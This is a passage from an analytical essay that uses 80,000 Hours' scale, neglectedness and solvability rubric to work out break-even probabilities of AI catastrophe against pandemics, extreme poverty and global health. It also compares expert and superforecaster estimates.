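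But most of the $10 billion may do little against an engineered pandemic. 80,000 Hours thinks that less than $100 million goes to the efforts that seem most effective in the worst cases. If only that money counts, the two problems tie on Ord's figures only if pandemics are less solvable than AI, so that doubling the spending on pandemics removes about a third as large a share of the problem as doubling the spending on AI. Deciding which spending to count can therefore change the comparison a hundredfold, while replacing Ord's probabilities with the superforecasters' changes it about thirteenfold.

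### Break-even probabilities

Since no source for p is beyond dispute, it often helps to reverse the calculation. Instead of choosing a probability and seeing which problem wins, one finds the probability at which the decision would change. If the rival problem's total score is T, and AI scores N for neglectedness and S for solvability, the two totals are equal when

18 + 2 log10(p) + N + S = T.

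Solving for p gives the break-even probability:

p* = 10^((T − 18 − N − S) / 2).

For extreme poverty, T is 18 and both N and S are 4, so p* is 10⁻⁴, or 0.01%. The next step is to see which estimates of p are above p* and which are below. If they are all on one side, the reader can stop arguing about p and work on the other inputs. If they fall on both sides, the reader has to decide which source to believe, but only about whether p is above or below p*.

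| Comparison | Break-even p | Estimates above it | Estimates below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale, against ending extreme poverty | 1% | AI researchers, Ord, Carlsmith, tournament experts | Tournament superforecasters, Thorstad |
| Scale, against curing cancer | 0.1% | The same, plus tournament superforecasters | Thorstad |
| Scale, against factory farming, if AI's original score was 16 | 0.01–0.1% | The same as for cancer | Thorstad |
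| Total, against extreme poverty, equal solvability | 0.01% | The same as for cancer | Thorstad |
| Total, against extreme poverty, if aid is 100 times as solvable | 1% | The same as in the first row | Tournament superforecasters, Thorstad |

The method also works on claims that come without a calculation. Todd writes in 80,000 Hours' ranking that work on AI risk is plausibly 100 times as valuable as work on global health. AI's advantage would disappear at a probability of 0.1% if he had 10% in mind, or at 0.05% if he had 5% in mind. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is above both thresholds, so a reader could accept it and still rank AI above global health, but work on AI would be about four to eight times as valuable, not 100 times.

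### The exchange rate between extinction and poverty

A more basic objection is that every comparison between columns relies on the rubric's exchange rates, which are uncertain. The 1% break-even for extreme poverty is one of these rates. 80,000 Hours says the rates depend on value judgements, such as how much future people and animals matter.

If someone thinks ending extreme poverty is worth a ten-percentage-point reduction in extinction risk, their break-even is 10%. Both tournament groups' forecasts are below that, so poverty ranks above AI whichever forecast they use. If they think it is worth only a tenth of a point, the break-even is 0.1%, both forecasts are above it, and AI ranks higher. Choosing between the experts and the superforecasters changes the order only for readers whose exchange rate is between 0.38% and 3%, which is within a factor of about three of the rubric's. Other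 readers will learn more about the ranking by examining their values than by comparing forecasters.

Several moderate doubts can together reverse even a six-point lead for AI. Replacing 10% with the superforecasters' 0.38% reduces the lead by 2.8 points. Raising the exchange rate from 1% to 10% reduces it by another two, as does assuming that aid is ten times as solvable as AI work. Poverty then comes out ahead by 0.8 points, although no single change would have been enough.

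Counting only the lives of people alive now avoids the rubric's exchange rate. 80,000 Hours calculates that lowering the chance that everyone dies by one percentage point is then equivalent to saving about 80 million people. Removing the experts' 3% risk would save 240 million people on average, and removing the superforecasters' 0.38% would save 30 million. This calculation works only with the extinction figures in the combined table, because a takeover that left people alive would not kill all 8 billion people.

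According to 80,000 Hours, around 10 million people in poorer countries die each year of illnesses that are cheap to prevent or manage. If solving that problem would prevent 20 years of such deaths, it would save 200 million people, and the probability of AI catastrophe would have to be 2.5% for AI to match it in scale. The experts' estimate is again just above the break-even probability, and the superforecasters' is far below it. Counting 50 years of deaths instead of 20 would raise the break-even to 6.25%.

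80,000 Hours says that AI and pandemics would plausibly remain its top problems even if it ignored future generations and animals, as long as it still thought transformative AI could arrive by 2030. Counting neglectedness strengthens its case. Global health gets about $300 billion a year and AI alignment and control gets $1 billion, so if the two problems were equally solvable, the break-even probability would fall from 2.5% to less than 0.01%. For global health to rank first, doubling its funding would have to solve at least 46 times as large a share of its problem as doubling the funding for AI would on the superforecasters' estimate, and at least 360 times as large a share on the experts' estimate.
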